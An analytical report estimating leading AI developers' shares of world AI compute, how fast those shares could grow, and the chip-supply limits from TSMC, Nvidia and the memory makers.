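# How fast a leading AI developer could raise its share of the world's AI compute

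## What compute share means and where it stands

AI compute is the computing power of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Nvidia makes most of these chips, while Google and Amazon design their own, the TPU and the Trainium. A few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models. At the end of 2025, the developer with the most compute used only a little over a tenth of the AI compute operating worldwide.

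Suppose a leading AI developer's models speed up its own research. Better models come sooner, customers pay more for them, and the company wants more chips to serve those customers and do more research. Could it control most of the world's AI compute within months, or would that take years? Forecasters already disagree about milder outcomes, in which no single company holds half. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects Anthropic and OpenAI together to control most of the available AI compute by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, a chart note on a Chinese financial news site. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of very fast AI progress, the largest two or three developers reach shares of only 15–20%.

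A takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI systems do much of the AI research. In a software-only takeoff, the gains come from better algorithms running on roughly the same stock of chips.

Compute share matters to a takeoff because it limits how much research a company can do at once. Experiments need chips, and so do copies of a model working as researchers or engineers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a developer with computing power equal to a million Nvidia H100 chips could simultaneously run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. In a software-only takeoff, the world's stock of chips hardly grows, so a developer can gain compute only by taking over chips that others are using.

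### Counting chips of different kinds

H100-equivalents (H100e) are a common unit for comparing different chips. The total for a set of identical chips is the number of chips times each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second, divided by the H100's 1,979 trillion. In a worked example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) puts Google's seventh-generation TPU at about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

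A chip's usefulness depends on its memory and its links to other chips as well as its peak speed, especially when a model works through many long tasks at once. Newer chips have improved more in memory and links than in peak speed. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity for such "agentic" inference (running a finished model) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of that agentic capacity by mid-2026 but only 50% of the peak compute, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). A developer with mostly Blackwell chips therefore has a larger share of this capacity than its share in H100e suggests. The size of the difference is uncertain, because Nvidia's GB300 delivered about half the calculated throughput in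 a check with a real model, Kimi K3.

Companies more often describe their scale in gigawatts (GW) of capacity, the electrical power that a data center's computing equipment can draw. OpenAI had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Gigawatts are a poor way to compare shares, because newer chips compute more per watt and people measure power at different points in a data center. A whole AI data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The world's AI data centers had about 30 GW in late 2025, a figure listed on Epoch AI's *Josh You* page. OpenAI's 1.9 GW is about 6% of that, little more than half its share in H100e. OpenAI most likely counts only computing equipment, while the world figure appears to cover entire facilities.

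### A share of what

Compute share is the fraction of the world's operating AI compute that one developer uses, whether it owns or rents the machines. A dominant share is half or more.

Shares look quite different when compute is counted by owner. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it was using over a million Trainium2 chips, but those chips belong to Amazon. The industry calls its biggest cloud and internet companies hyperscalers. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of the compute they used.

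Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and it is debatable whose compute that is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assigns these chips according to who pays for them. It counts them as Anthropic's, because Anthropic pays for the chips behind such services, but not as OpenAI's, because Microsoft bore the cost of serving OpenAI's models. This choice may change an estimate by 10–25%. "Use" here means only that the chips are available to the developer, who may leave some idle.

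The installed base is all AI compute operating at a given date, and new compute is what comes into operation over a period. The distinction matters in Patel's forecast, where Anthropic and OpenAI take half of the new compute by the end of 2027 but come to hold most of the world's compute only because new chips do three to five times as much per watt as the previous generation. The installed base has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Luke Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The compute sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

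A developer's share of operating compute depends on how long sold chips take to start running. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If a sold chip takes one quarter to start running, the stock operating at the end of December equals everything sold by the end of September, about 16 million. If it takes two quarters, the stock is about 12 million. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e, so its share was about 11% with a one-quarter delay or about 15% with a two-quarter delay. Dividing by all chips sold would give under 9%.

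There is little evidence on the lag. CoreWeave, a neocloud (a newer company that mainly rents out AI chips), needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. These short installation times favour the larger estimate of the stock and the smaller share. But Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server builder, and the cloud company may wait longer for the finished machine. Overheating racks also delayed many of Nvidia's GB200 systems for months in early 2025. Epoch AI uses 16 million as its reference case, and 11% seems the better single estimate of OpenAI's share.

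### Five developers at the end of 2025

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025. The last two columns show each median divided by the two possible sizes of the operating stock.

| Developer | Compute used, median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Share if 16 million operate | Share if 12 million operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% | 15% |
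| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% | 5% |

SpaceXAI is the former xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. None of the five companies publishes a full count of its chips, so Epoch AI estimates the counts from indirect evidence. It builds a formula with uncertain inputs for each company, draws the inputs at random many times, and reports the median result and the 5th and 95th percentiles.

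OpenAI's figure is the best supported, because the company disclosed its power capacity in gigawatts. Epoch AI assumes that each year's added power went to the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time, and converts that mix to H100e. As a check, it also estimates OpenAI's compute from the $16.3 billion the company reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025. At that year's prices, this gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the first result. Across the two stock sizes, the interval for OpenAI would put its share between about 8% and 18%. The true range is probably narrower, because a longer installation lag reduces both the world's operating stock and the fraction of OpenAI's chips that were the powerful new Blackwells.

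Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's compute relies mainly on a figure from a rival, OpenAI, which told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI widens its margin of error because of the source, and assumes that Trainium2 chips, which compute less per watt than Blackwells, drew about half of that power. Amazon's Indiana campus, which it built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e by itself, so a total above a million is plausible. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, which fits poorly with OpenAI's claim that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the gap.

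The estimates for DeepMind and Meta rest mostly on guesses about how the parent companies divide their machines, so their intervals are wide. Google owned about 5 million H100e, and Epoch AI assumes that about 69% of it was running and that DeepMind got 46% of the running part. The SpaceXAI estimate requires less guessing because SpaceX has described its two Colossus data centers near Memphis in some detail. Epoch AI estimates in its documentation that SpaceXAI had 635,000 H100e (587,000–787,000), slightly more than in the table. This estimate allows for a one-in-three chance that part of a further building phase was already running.

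When Epoch AI released its data in September 2026, the newest figures were for December 2025. More recent evidence on individual companies points to large changes. A million Trainium2 chips are equivalent to roughly 660,000 H100e, more than half of Anthropic's estimated total for December, and in May 2026 it also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, from SpaceX. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, compared with a reported $6.8 billion in all of 2025. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e by the middle of 2026, with about 1.1 million left for its own lab. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple what it spent in 2025. Anthropic may well have passed DeepMind by now, but the world's stock of compute has also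 grown, and these figures aren't enough to calculate any company's current share.

### Who uses the rest

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of a stock of 16 million. They would be 51% of a stock of 12 million, but that share is too high because a two-quarter lag would also lower the estimates for DeepMind and Meta. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that the five together probably had less than half.

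Google and Meta hold a large part of the remainder. They own about a third of the world's AI compute, and their frontier labs get perhaps half of it. Google rents much of the other half to outside customers, and both companies use some to run recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Cloud companies may use up to another 5% of the world total to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers.

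Epoch AI also lists other possible users of compute without estimating their shares. These include smaller developers of language models, companies running open-weight models (models that anyone can download), and users of AI for images, video, biology and robotics. Chinese companies also own compute, including Huawei's Ascend chips, and the five-company table leaves out the leading Chinese labs. Little of this looks like spare capacity. Meta attributes much of a 30% rise in time spent on Instagram videos to its AI recommendations, and long-term contracts cover much of the compute that cloud companies rent out.

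### What a jump to half would need

If the world's stock had stayed fixed at 16 million H100e, OpenAI would have had to add 6.3 million to the 1.7 million it had at the end of 2025 to reach half, or 8 million. That is more than Google owned, and more than the other four developers in the table used combined. To close such a gap within months, a developer would need compute that already exists or arrives in time, the means to pay for it, holders willing to give it up, and the ability to use it.

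Timing is hard because developers order compute far ahead. Anthropic orders compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), a trade newsletter's reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering. In the prospectus, Anthropic said that customer demand exceeds the compute it can get and that it had underestimated its needs in the past.

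Anthropic's finances look healthier. It took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to the same prospectus (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A dominant share would multiply that bill several times over, and revenue or borrowing would have to grow to cover it.

Whether the holders of compute will sell it depends partly on whether they compete with the buyer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft both supply Anthropic and compete with it, and Anthropic warned investors that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". Still, competitors do sometimes provide compute. SpaceX built Colossus 1 for its own lab but later rented the site to Anthropic.

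Then the developer has to get its software running on the machines. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, and says the software that assigns work among them took "years of significant investment to build". OpenAI's fleet in 2025 was almost entirely Nvidia chips. About three-quarters of the compute Google owned was in TPUs, so even if Google had handed over its machines, OpenAI would have had to adapt its software before it could use most of them.

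## How quickly a share can change

The estimate that OpenAI would have needed 6.3 million more H100e to hold half of the world's AI compute assumes a fixed world stock of chips, but that stock roughly tripled in 2025. A developer can therefore gain share by buying new chips, without taking existing ones from others, and it loses share when its own stock grows more slowly than the world's. Two formulas show how fast a share can change. One describes a developer whose compute grows at a steady rate, and the other describes a developer that obtains a large part of chipmakers' total output.

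### Steady growth

Call the developer's starting share s. Suppose its compute multiplies by d every year and the world's multiplies by w. After t years,

share = s × (d ÷ w)ᵗ

How fast a developer's share changes depends only on the ratio of its compute growth rate to the world's. If the developer quadruples its compute every year while the world's compute triples, its share rises by a third each year. Starting from 12%, close to OpenAI's share at the end of 2025, it would reach 16% after one year, 21% after two, 28% after three, 38% after four and 51% after five.

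Most of that fourfold growth only keeps the developer's share from falling. To reach half of the world's AI compute in one year, while the total triples, the developer would have to increase its own compute 12.5-fold. Reaching half in six months would take a more than sevenfold increase over that period.

The steady path cannot continue indefinitely either, because a developer whose compute grows faster than the world's needs a larger part of the new compute each year. In this example, it takes 18% of the world's new compute in the first year and 57% in the fifth. Once it had two-thirds of the installed base, it would need all of the world's new compute to quadruple its own again.

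### Taking part of the new compute

Treat the installed base at the start as 1, of which the developer has s. Over some period the base grows by a factor G, so the new compute is G − 1. The developer takes a fraction f of it and ends up with s + f(G − 1). Dividing by the new total gives

share = (s + f(G − 1)) ÷ G

If 16 million H100e are in operation, a developer with 12% of them has 1.9 million. If the world's stock triples in a year, it reaches 48 million, of which 32 million are new. A developer that gets a third of the new ones adds 10.7 million and ends the year with 12.6 million, or 26% of the total. The table gives the results for a developer that starts with 12% while the world's stock triples each year.

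| Part of new compute taken | Share after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 17% | 21% | 26% |
| Half | 21% | 28% | 37% |
| All | 33% | 49% | 71% |

Even a developer that got every new AI chip in the world would need slightly more than six months to reach half of the world's AI compute. To reach half in a year, it would need about 69% of the new compute, or 22 million H100e. Because growth compounds, only about 5 million of the year's 32 million new H100e arrive in the first three months.

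The formula assumes that nobody retires old chips. Retirements would slightly raise the developer's share. If everyone scrapped a tenth of their old chips during the year and the world's total still tripled, the developer on course for 50% would reach 52%.

The same formula can be written as f + (s − f) ÷ G. The gap between the developer's share, s, and the fraction of new compute it takes, f, shrinks by the factor G, so its share moves toward f but never passes it. A developer that takes half of all new compute every year gets closer to half of the installed base but never reaches it.

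This is why fast world growth helps a buyer of new chips. When the world's compute triples in a year, the gap between the developer's share of new compute and its share of the total shrinks to a third, compared with half when the world's compute only doubles. With doubling, reaching a 50% share within a year would take 88% of the new compute instead of 69%, and taking all the new compute for six months would raise the developer's share to only 38%. If the stock did not grow at all, the developer could raise its share only by getting existing machines from their current users.

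When one developer's share rises, the others' shares fall even if they keep all their chips. If the world's compute triples in a year, a company that starts with 12% and buys nothing ends with 4%. If a developer that started with 12% instead got all of that year's new compute, the rest of the world's share would drop from 88% to 29%.

Growth in the world's compute would still dilute the leader's share after it reached half. Suppose the leader has 24 million of the world's 48 million H100e, and the world's total triples again over the following year. The leader would need to add 48 million H100e that year to stay at half, more than twice the 22 million it added to get there.

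### What growth has looked like

OpenAI has the longest public record. Its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), reported in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that its power capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025. Its compute grew faster. By Epoch AI's conversion, OpenAI went from 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase in two years. Much of the difference between the growth in power and in compute comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Based on the server figures in Epoch AI's model, a Blackwell GB200 provides about 1.8 times as much peak compute per watt as an H100.

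This trend covers only two years, and the early figures are rough. If OpenAI rounded its 0.2 GW for 2023 and 0.6 GW for 2024 to the nearest 0.1 GW, its growth in 2024 could have been anything from 2.2-fold to 4.3-fold. The growth estimate for 2025 depends on the method. Using OpenAI's cloud spending, Epoch AI estimates that the company had 506,000 H100e at the end of 2024, which implies that it grew only about 3.2-fold in 2025, barely faster than the world's AI compute. Epoch AI prefers its estimate based on power, which gives about 4.5-fold growth, because that method needs fewer assumptions. Friar warned that growth isn't smooth and that compute requires commitments years in advance.

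According to Epoch AI, the world's installed base tripled in 2025, and companies installed 2.7 times as much new compute as in 2024. If OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold, its share rose from about 7% to 11%, and it took about 13% of the roughly 10.7 million H100e of new compute. Jumping to a half share in one year would require taking 69% of the new compute.

Anthropic increased its compute nearly sixfold in 2025, from a smaller base of about 209,000 H100e, and took about 9% of the new compute. Epoch AI also estimates that compute roughly quadrupled at Google's and Meta's labs in 2025 and roughly tripled at SpaceXAI. But the 2024 figures for Google and Meta rest on very loose guesses, and Epoch AI calls its own split for Google "fairly unprincipled".

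Epoch AI expects the world's AI compute to grow two- to threefold in 2026, after tripling in 2025. Hyperscalers' capital spending is growing about 70% a year, and a dollar buys about 30% more AI compute each year, so the compute added in 2026 should be about 2.2 times the amount added in 2025. That would make the installed base grow about 2.5-fold.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Spending rose from $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If that pace continued, spending would grow only about 50% a year. But the compute in Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

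If growth in the world's AI compute slowed from threefold to 2.5-fold a year, a developer that still managed to quadruple its own compute every year would go from 12% of the total to half in three years instead of five, because the total would grow more slowly. But a developer trying to get there in one year by buying new chips would need 75% of them instead of 69%, because there would be fewer to buy.

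### Forecasts of where the share is going

In May 2026, Epoch AI worked through the steady case for OpenAI and Anthropic together. If the two start with a combined 20% of the world's compute, and their compute again grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, their share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80% within five. Epoch AI calls this a "naïve illustration", and the second formula shows where it becomes less realistic. The table shows the path year by year.

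| Year | Combined share at year's end | Part of the year's new compute required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 84% | 95% |

The first two or three rows are a serious possibility. In the fifth year, Google, Meta, China and every other buyer would have to share a twentieth of the new chips. Epoch AI warns that buying the compute the two labs don't yet use may be difficult and expensive. Once they were using all of it, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's. For their compute to keep quadrupling after that, AI capital spending would have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion.

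On this path the two companies' combined share passes half in a little over three years, around the middle of 2029. If they split their 84% in year five evenly, each would have 42%, and neither would be dominant.

OpenAI's own plans, which Epoch AI reported in May, are for slightly slower growth. The company expected "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, and its compute in H100e perhaps 3.3-fold if chips keep improving at the recent pace. Its share would rise from 11% to about 14% by the end of 2027 if the world's compute triples each year, or to about 20% if it grows 2.5-fold a year.

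SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, expects more, starting from signed contracts instead of growth rates. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an August 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he forecasts that the world will add about 30 GW of AI compute in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and roughly 70 GW in 2028. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take about 30% of the new compute in 2026 and 40% to 50% in 2027, reaching half by the end of that year. These fractions are close to the first two rows of Epoch AI's path, although Patel counts watts and Epoch AI counts H100e. By late 2028, he expects the two labs to be "controlling most of the usable flops in the world on their own".

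He gives two reasons for that last step. The labs' part of new compute keeps rising, and the three- to fivefold gain per watt in the newest chips gives whoever buys the latest gigawatts more than a proportional share of the world's computing power. (That is well above the 1.8 for peak speed, and presumably reflects how fast the chips run real models.)

But better chips can't do this alone. Like a larger G in the second formula, they make the old stock count for less, so the labs' share moves faster toward the fraction of new compute they take, though not beyond it. Unless the two labs get better chips than other buyers in the same year, they must take more than half of the new compute for some time before they can hold most of the world's compute.

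Patel's own numbers allow a rough check. He accepts that the world will have over 200 GW by the end of 2028. Subtracting the 150 GW added over three years leaves about 50 GW at the start of 2026. Suppose each new watt does four times as much as an old one, and the labs take 30% of new watts in 2026 and 45% in 2027. If they take half in 2028, they end that year with about 42% of the world's compute, and if they take three-quarters, about 52%. So his forecast depends on how much they take in 2028, the year covered by the fewest contracts.

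A base of 50 GW looks high. Epoch AI's January count of the world's AI chips came to just over 10 GW, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, and its estimate for whole data centers was about 30 GW. The choice of base hardly matters by 2028, because the new chips far outweigh the old ones either way. Starting from 30 GW, the two results become 43% and 54%.

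Patel is more guarded about 2028. The host, Dwarkesh Patel (no relation), assumed each lab's capacity would triple every year, from 2 GW at the start of 2026 to 54 GW at the end of 2028, and asked how much of the world's compute that would be. Patel replied that to reach 100 GW between them, the labs would have to take 70–80% of that year's new compute, which he called a very aggressive goal. Compute costs $10–15 million per megawatt, and the labs would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt to outbid everyone else. He thinks they could afford it, since Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt. But Google, Meta and Amazon might refuse to sell that much. Regulators might also delay the labs' best models, which would stall the labs' revenue per megawatt and therefore their ability to outbid others.

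The early part of his forecast is holding up so far. Epoch AI estimates that the two labs took about 22% of new compute in 2025, so 30% in 2026 continues the trend. But if each lab grows from about 2 GW to barely 5 GW, together they add 6 or 7 GW, little more than a fifth of the 30 GW of new compute. To reach 30%, both would have to end the year nearer 6.5 GW, which would fit Patel's remark that they have grown three- to fourfold.

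In an earlier 2026 episode, Patel had said it would be "really tough" for Anthropic to get well above 5 GW by the end of the year, but in August he expected it to. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute in the third quarter, and that this was growing fourfold a year. At that pace it would reach about $67 billion a year by the end of December, enough for 4.5 to 6.7 GW at the going price Patel gives. Anthropic pays SpaceX far more than that price for some machines, so 5 GW seems achievable but not certain.

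The sources differ more for 2027. Patel's figures put the two labs at about 35 GW together by the end of the year, or 17 to 18 GW each. That is about 50% more than the 12 GW that Epoch AI inferred from OpenAI's plans. Those plans may have grown since, because OpenAI has kept signing deals with suppliers.

The oldest and most cautious forecast, AI 2027, projected in April 2025 that the world's compute would grow 2.25-fold a year. Chips would become 1.35 times as efficient each year, and factories would produce 1.65 times as much chip area, limited by advanced packaging and memory. The leading company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. The forecast uses OpenAI as an example of the leader, with its share of the world's compute rising from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027, and Anthropic's rising from 4% to 11%.

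AI 2027 forecast that the leader would have 9% of the world's AI compute from July 2025 to February 2026. This was about right, as OpenAI had just under 9% of all the chips sold by December 2025. The world's stock and OpenAI's compute both grew faster than projected, so the two errors cancelled. The power forecast was less accurate, with the world's AI data centers projected to need 15 GW in 2025, about half of Epoch AI's later estimate.

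It was also wrong about which companies would gain. It projected that SpaceXAI would add 1.3 million H100e in 2025 and hold 12% of the world's compute by the end of 2027, assuming the company used everything it owned. At the end of 2025, the company's entire fleet was about half the size of the addition projected for that year. SpaceX has since rented part of its fleet to Anthropic and agreed to rent another part to Google, and deals like these can be enough to make a forecast of the leaders' share wrong.

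AI 2027 is the only one of these forecasts that includes a takeoff. In its scenario, AI systems make AI research four times as fast at the start of 2027 and 2,000 times as fast by the last quarter. Over the same year, the leader's share of compute rises only from about 15% to about 20%. The leader's compute grows from an average of 7 million H100e in the first quarter to 15 million in the fourth, mostly because the world's total stock is growing.

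## Chips from Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers

To reach half of the world's AI compute within a year, a developer would need about 69% of the new chips. Nearly all of them pass through the same few factories, and other customers have already ordered much of what those factories will make. The number of chips a developer could redirect to itself depends on how long chips take to make and how much suppliers would favor one customer.

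### From order to delivery

Nvidia designs its chips but pays other companies to make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chipmaker, makes the processors on silicon wafers, thin discs that it later cuts into chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. TSMC then does most of the advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, using a method it calls CoWoS. Server builders put the finished units into racks and ship them to data centers.

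| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Processor wafers | 3–4 months |
| High-bandwidth memory, made alongside the processors | 5–6 months |
| Advanced packaging and testing | 1–2 months |
| Server assembly, testing and shipping | 1–2 months |

These are rules of thumb, because companies rarely publish times for individual steps. They imply that a server takes five to eight months if the memory is in stock and seven to ten if it isn't.

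Company accounts point to a similar total. TSMC held 87 days of inventory in mid-2026, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Nvidia had $32 billion of inventory in July, equal to the production cost of about four months of its sales, according to its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Together, the two inventories come to about seven months. This is only a rough check, because both companies were stocking up for new products and the figure excludes server builders' inventory.

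Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the H100 generation, and Rubin, the next generation, could take up to seven times as long, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. But hyperscalers installed their first Rubin systems and put them to work in about a month, half the time the first Blackwell systems took, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

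Once TSMC starts processing a wafer, it can't change which kind of chip the wafer will produce, so a half-made Nvidia processor can't become a Google TPU. But Nvidia can change who receives a chip until the day it ships. A sudden order can't increase the supply of chips for at least half a year, so until then the buyer can only get chips meant for somebody else.

### How long new capacity takes

Packaging is the quickest step to expand. Equipment makers need at least seven to nine months to deliver packaging machines (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*), and TSMC then has to install and test them. A line ordered today would start packaging chips in about a year. Deliveries used to take three to six months, and Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC has stopped bargaining for its usual discounts so that the machines arrive on time.

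A rich developer could easily pay for more packaging. TSMC plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026 and will spend 10–20% of that, at most about $13 billion, on packaging, testing, mask making and a few other things. That maximum is about a quarter of what OpenAI expected to spend on compute this year. But even if a developer doubled TSMC's packaging budget immediately, the equipment would take most of a year to arrive.

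TSMC is already expanding fast. It doesn't confirm figures for CoWoS, and the estimates in circulation differ:

- Industry estimates that Tom's Hardware cites give about 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027.
- A broker's report expects 180,000 by the end of 2027 and 220,000 a year later, according to UDN's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估*, from a Taiwanese news site.
- Taiwanese press reports put it at 130,000 at the end of 2026 and 260,000 at the end of 2028, according to TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026).

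All three are expanding capacity to around 200,000 wafers a month within two years, so roughly half of the lines running in late 2028 would be ones not yet built.

Other packagers add a little capacity. Amkor, ASE and UMC are picking up customers that TSMC can't serve, and Intel has a rival packaging method, EMIB-T, that suits the custom chips of companies like Google and Amazon. Analysts cited by TecnoAndroid put Intel's capacity at the equivalent of 15,000–20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000–45,000 in 2028. That is about a tenth of TSMC's capacity in 2027 and less than about a fifth in 2028.

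A new plant for processor wafers takes two to three years to build, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026). Even a finished building needs most of a year before it produces anything. TSMC has completed its second Arizona plant and is installing equipment there, but it doesn't expect volume production until the third quarter of 2027, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026). A new plant in Tainan should open in the first half of 2027, another there in the first half of 2028, and one in Japan later in 2028. TSMC is trying to build and equip about 20 plants at once, compared with its usual four or five, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. A new manufacturing process takes five to seven years.

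TSMC's 3-nanometer and 2-nanometer lines were short of capacity by the third quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen 2026). In April 2025, AI 2027 had called wafers "very unlikely" to limit AI chip production over the next three years, because AI used only a few percent of TSMC's most advanced lines and some of those lines were partly idle.

TSMC has some faster options. It is converting equipment from its older 5-nanometer process to 3-nanometer work. AI chips could also use some of the lines that make smartphone chips if phone makers buy fewer wafers. Smartphones brought in 22% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter, and Wei said that rising component prices are hurting demand for consumer products. But every extra processor would still need packaging and memory.

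Memory is the tightest limit at the moment. Its makers can convert lines from ordinary memory to HBM, but a new memory plant, like a new processor plant, takes years to build. Nvidia expects memory prices to rise further in 2027, and it expects limited supply to hold back its sales at least until its fiscal 2028 ends in January 2028. That second forecast covers Nvidia's supply as a whole, although the trade site CIO Dive reads it as a forecast for memory. Nvidia has also signed memory contracts that run for several years, which suggests it doesn't expect memory to be plentiful soon.

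### How the suppliers share out their output

TSMC plans its capacity years ahead with its customers and their customers, mainly cloud companies. In late 2025, customers were talking to it up to three years before they needed the chips, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). To check that demand is real, TSMC has sent teams to the United States to see how data-center construction and power supply are progressing, according to UDN's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026). A developer that asked for a huge number of chips but had nowhere to put them would probably not get them.

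TSMC's largest customers hold most of its scarce capacity, although Wei has said the company doesn't "play favorites among our customers" (Wccftech, *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*). Chen's sources in the supply chain say that Nvidia and Apple dominate the advanced wafer lines and the packaging, and that Amazon's chip unit recently won more 3-nanometer capacity. None of these companies publishes its allocation. TSMC seldom deals with AI developers, so a developer that runs on Nvidia chips has to persuade Nvidia to sell it more.

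Nvidia secures supply by ordering years ahead. Its commitments to suppliers grew from $119 billion at the end of April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, mostly because of memory contracts. Of the October total, $69 billion falls in the quarter ending in January 2027, $203 billion in fiscal 2028, $92 billion in fiscal 2029 and $26 billion after that. Nvidia also pays to enlarge its suppliers' plants. It has made agreements worth nearly $3 billion with Amkor and is investing billions more at the chip packager SPIL, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026). Kinsus, which makes the boards that chips are mounted on, will more than triple the capacity it sets aside for Nvidia.

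Nvidia's commitments to suppliers for fiscal 2028 seem to cover nearly the whole year's production. Its sales are on course for about $425 billion in fiscal 2027, and it expects them to grow about 75% the next year, to some $740 billion. At the gross margin it expects, 72–73%, producing those goods should cost roughly $200 billion, almost exactly what it has already promised its suppliers. The real match must be less exact, since some of the parts will go into later products, but Nvidia is clearly not waiting for new orders before arranging its 2027 production.

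Every major hyperscaler, AI cloud and server maker had ordered Rubin systems by the time shipments began in August 2026. Amazon has agreed to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs between then and mid-2028, or about 250,000 per quarter. Nvidia expects OpenAI to deploy about 12 GW through 2030, counting existing and planned commitments.

Nvidia's sales are spread across many customers. In the quarter that ended in October, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data-center products, or 56%, and everyone else bought $47.5 billion. Microsoft was the largest customer in 2025, with about 21% of data-center revenue, according to Epoch AI. Meta had about 13%, Amazon and Google about 9% each, and Oracle 7–8%. A developer that wanted half of Nvidia's output would need a share more than twice as large as Microsoft's.

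### Trying to jump the queue

A developer with soaring revenue that wants far more chips than it has ordered could offer to pay more. Nvidia earns about $40 billion for each gigawatt of Rubin systems, so a 25% premium would cost $10 billion per gigawatt, or about $2 million a year for each megawatt if the machines last five years. Dylan Patel estimates that Anthropic has earned up to $50 million per megawatt, so the premium would be a small expense.

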